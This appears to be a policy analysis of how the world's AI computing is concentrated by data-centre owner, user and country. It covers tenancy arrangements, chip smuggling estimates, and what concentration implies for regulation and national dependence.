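| Fairwater Atlanta | 769,000 | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft (both likely) |

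The computing in the table looks more concentrated by user than by owner. Five companies own roughly comparable sites, but only Meta is the sole user of its own. OpenAI or Anthropic is a listed user at each of the other four, which have 84 percent of the computing.

The sites under construction follow the same pattern. OpenAI or Anthropic is a known or likely user at eight of the eleven large US projects due by 2028, and those eight account for about three-quarters of the planned IT power. Other users will take some of that power at shared sites, so the two companies' portion is smaller. Still, use of the very large sites is more concentrated than the two companies' share of the world's computing would suggest.

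A tenant normally decides what runs on the chips it rents. At New Carlisle, Amazon bought the Trainium chips and paid for the buildings, but Anthropic uses them for its own models. Anthropic also rents from SpaceXAI, a direct competitor. SpaceXAI built Colossus 1 to train its own Grok models, then rented all of it and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic for up to $15 billion a year. That is more than Anthropic spent on all its computing in 2025.

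An owner still has considerable power over its tenants. It chooses whom to rent to, sets the price, decides whether to expand the site and can take the chips back when the contract ends. A developer that lost a million H100e could not quickly replace them, because there is little spare capacity on that scale. How much this matters depends on the length of the contracts and the conditions for ending them, which are mostly secret.

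Renting from several companies gives Anthropic and OpenAI some protection against a dispute with any one supplier. Anthropic uses capacity from Amazon, Google, CoreWeave and SpaceXAI, and OpenAI uses capacity from Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave, Amazon and Google. Such a dispute would be expensive but probably wouldn't put either developer out of business. They are less protected against a general rise in rents, because most of their suppliers are the same few companies. Hourly prices for GPUs rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026.

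In another arrangement, Microsoft and Amazon keep more control by running OpenAI's or Anthropic's models on their own chips and selling access to their cloud customers. The developer gets part of the revenue but doesn't operate the hardware, so it isn't obvious which company should count as the user. Epoch AI estimates that including this computing would raise OpenAI's total by around 25 percent.

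So owners do not generally control how their chips are used. Meta does, as do Google and Microsoft where they run their own models, and SpaceXAI does for whatever part of Colossus 2 it keeps for itself. Elsewhere, a landlord and a tenant share control.

### Which country the chips are in

The most common figure for the American share dates from May 2025, when Epoch AI reported that the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China had 15 percent. But in the abstract of the underlying study, Pilz and colleagues give 75 and 15 percent as shares "in our dataset", which covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputing capacity.

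The dataset's omissions could bias the American share in either direction. Leaving out many of Google's and Amazon's clusters, most of which are in the United States, lowers the American share, while missing Chinese systems raises it. The Federal Reserve (2026), which charted the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because coverage is limited and China's computing infrastructure is opaque. It left China out of its chart of planned capacity.

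Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* describes a newer estimate that doesn't rely on publicity. It uses customs records to track chips across borders and adds the chips China makes itself. By this estimate, 72 percent of the AI computing added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China.

| Estimate | United States | China | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known clusters, May 2025 | about 75% | 15% | not given here |
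| Customs records, total since 2022 | 72% | about 10% | not given here |
| Europe 2031, current, by power | not given here | about 11% | about 5% |
| Europe 2031, current, by H100e | not given here | about 5% | not given here |
| Europe 2031 forecast for 2031, by power | just under 70% | about 15% | just over 5% |

The two American figures are close even though the methods differ, so a share of around three-quarters is probably right. There is no sign of a rise, and the drop from 75 to 72 percent isn't evidence of a decline, because the first figure covers the stock of known clusters in a single month and the second covers all additions since 2022.

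China's share is much less certain. Chinese chips need more electricity for the same computing, so China's share is about twice as large when measured in power instead of H100e. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e had entered China illegally by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. That range is equivalent to 1.4 to 8 percent of all the computing sold worldwide.

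Smuggling also distorts customs records. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Anyone using only the Malaysian figures would place about $3 billion of servers in the wrong country.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives a higher estimate, about 2.8 million H100e, or roughly 14 percent of the 20.2 million sold worldwide through 2025. The estimate includes chips abroad that Chinese companies use remotely. One writer counted the chips China could have obtained, and another worked out how many its developers would need. They got nearly the same answer, but ChinaTalk claims only that the estimate is right to within a factor of ten.

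Europe's share was 6 to 7 percent in early 2025, according to estimates cited in Europe 2031, and has since fallen to about 5 percent. Europe 2031 forecasts that it will rise to 8 percent in 2028 and then fall again, but the rise depends on companies completing most of their announced projects.

The United States has an even larger share of the very large sites than of the total. All five sites in the November ranking are American, as were all but two of the sites that had reached 100,000 H100e by June. The exceptions were Alibaba's Zhangbei site in China, with about 130,000, and a site in Malaysia. Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Epoch AI's listing is skewed toward American sites, but the order at the top would change only if the listing were missing a very large foreign site.

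The US sites cluster in a few states. Texas has 14 of the 96 sites listed in early November, Ohio and Virginia have 7 each, and Nebraska and Iowa have 4 each. A decision by one state can therefore affect a sizeable part of the industry, as the Texas pause on grid connections did.

The largest sites are in the United States for now, but their growth won't necessarily keep the American share of the world's computing high, as IFP suggests it will. The largest site has about 3 percent of the world's computing, so the national share depends mostly on hundreds of smaller sites. Europe 2031 forecasts a slightly lower American share in 2031, partly because of gigawatt projects in the Gulf, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil. The projects announced there total almost 24 gigawatts, though many may never be built.

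### Where location and control part

Counting chips by country can give a misleading picture of who controls them. Several large sites involve companies from more than one country.

| Site | Location | Chip owner | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE | United Arab Emirates | G42 (Emirati) | OpenAI (American) |
| Sines | Portugal | Nscale (British) | Microsoft (American) |
| Batam | Indonesia | Oracle (American) | not identified |
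| Nusajaya | Malaysia | not identified | not identified |
| Lake Mariner | United States | Fluidstack | Anthropic (American), G42 (Emirati) |

The site at Sines, Portugal, houses a British company's chips, which Microsoft uses to serve its customers. Its 32,000 H100e count toward Europe's share of compute if chips are counted by location, and toward the American share if they are counted by user. Portugal can tax the site, inspect it or cut off its power, but it has no say over which models Microsoft runs there, beyond what European law requires of any company.

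In June 2026, Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE to open with about 250,000 H100e in December and to reach 2 million by January 2028, more than four times the capacity projected for Sines. The site counts towards the Emirates by both location and ownership, because the Emirati company G42 owns the chips, but the listed user is an American developer. The reverse is true at Lake Mariner in the United States, where G42, one of the site's users, rents computing.

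DayOne's Nusajaya site in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, was the fifth-largest in the world by IT power in early November, with 473 megawatts. Epoch AI's June series listed neither the owner nor the user of the site's chips. The capacity counts towards Malaysia's total, but the public record doesn't show which country's companies benefit from it.

Remote use matters most for China. Epoch AI notes that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing outside China, subject to sanctions checks and limits on what they use it for. A Chinese company could therefore run its model in another country on chips that the United States won't allow into China. Estimates based on the chips' location miss this use, but ChinaTalk tries to include it in its estimate.

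American companies very likely own a larger share of the world's AI computing than the 72 percent located in the United States, though probably only slightly larger. The five US hyperscalers alone own 71 percent, and SpaceXAI, CoreWeave and other American companies add to that. The difference can't be calculated reliably, because the two estimates use different methods and the nationality of a large part of the "Other" category is unknown.

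### Regulation, market power and national dependence

A government that inspected the five largest sites to oversee the training of frontier models would cover only about a tenth of the world's computing capacity. A developer could still train a substantial model at another site, since more than 20 sites have at least 100,000 H100e. Even inspecting every site on Epoch AI's list would cover only about half of the world's capacity, and many of those sites are outside any one government's jurisdiction.

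Rules for owners would reach further, because five American companies own 71 percent of the world's AI computing, including what they have abroad, and the US government could require them all to report who rents their chips. ChinaTalk recommends such rules for cloud companies, because the government can't otherwise see how much computing Chinese companies use remotely. They would be least effective for chips whose owners nobody has identified, such as those at Nusajaya.

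A cloud company can tell a regulator that Anthropic rents New Carlisle, but Anthropic is the one that knows whether it is using the site to train a new model or to answer users. A rule about particular models would therefore have to apply to developers as well as cloud companies. Such a rule is easier to apply while there are few developers, and the tenancies at the largest sites suggest that very few have access to a million H100e.

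Market power depends more on who owns the sites than on how large each one is. A company with many medium-sized sites can charge as much for computing as one with a single enormous site. None of the five hyperscalers has a majority of the world's chips, and they compete for tenants such as Anthropic. They have more power over smaller customers, who can't sign contracts worth billions of dollars or get priority for new capacity.

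Chip scarcity strengthens this concentration further. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that chip production has become the main limit on new computing and can't expand quickly, because factories take years to build. It warns that rising chip costs could price out researchers and scientists. The largest buyers can order years ahead, so a shortage is likely to favour them, whether they put the chips in one place or many.

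The large sites give a few developers a very large number of well-connected chips in one place, which others can't easily get. This advantage is specific to training, and it benefits only developers that can fill such a site or persuade an owner to build one. If the industry learns to train frontier models across several campuses, the advantage will shift to whoever has the most chips in total, and Google would gain the most.

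The different kinds of concentration are easiest to confuse in discussions of national dependence. Europe 2031 argues that foreign governments and companies will hesitate to cut a continent off from AI if it owns a meaningful share of the world's computing power. But its forecast counts data centres by location, and on that basis it calls France, Norway and Germany the largest "compute owners" of 2031. If American companies own or rent most of the chips in those data centres, hosting them gives Europe less leverage than Europe 2031 assumes.

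Hosting still has some value because a government has legal authority over buildings on its territory. In an emergency, it could seize the chips or stop the owner from removing them. But it would not have the models that had been running on them, and it would need replacement chips from American suppliers within a few years.

Europe 2031 assumes that chip manufacturers are already producing close to their maximum, so in the short term, more computing in Europe would mean less elsewhere. In the paper's more ambitious scenario, Europe triples its share of the world's AI computing to 15 percent by 2031, mostly at the expense of the United States, whose share falls by about 9 percentage points. Europe would still have to buy nearly all the chips from American companies.
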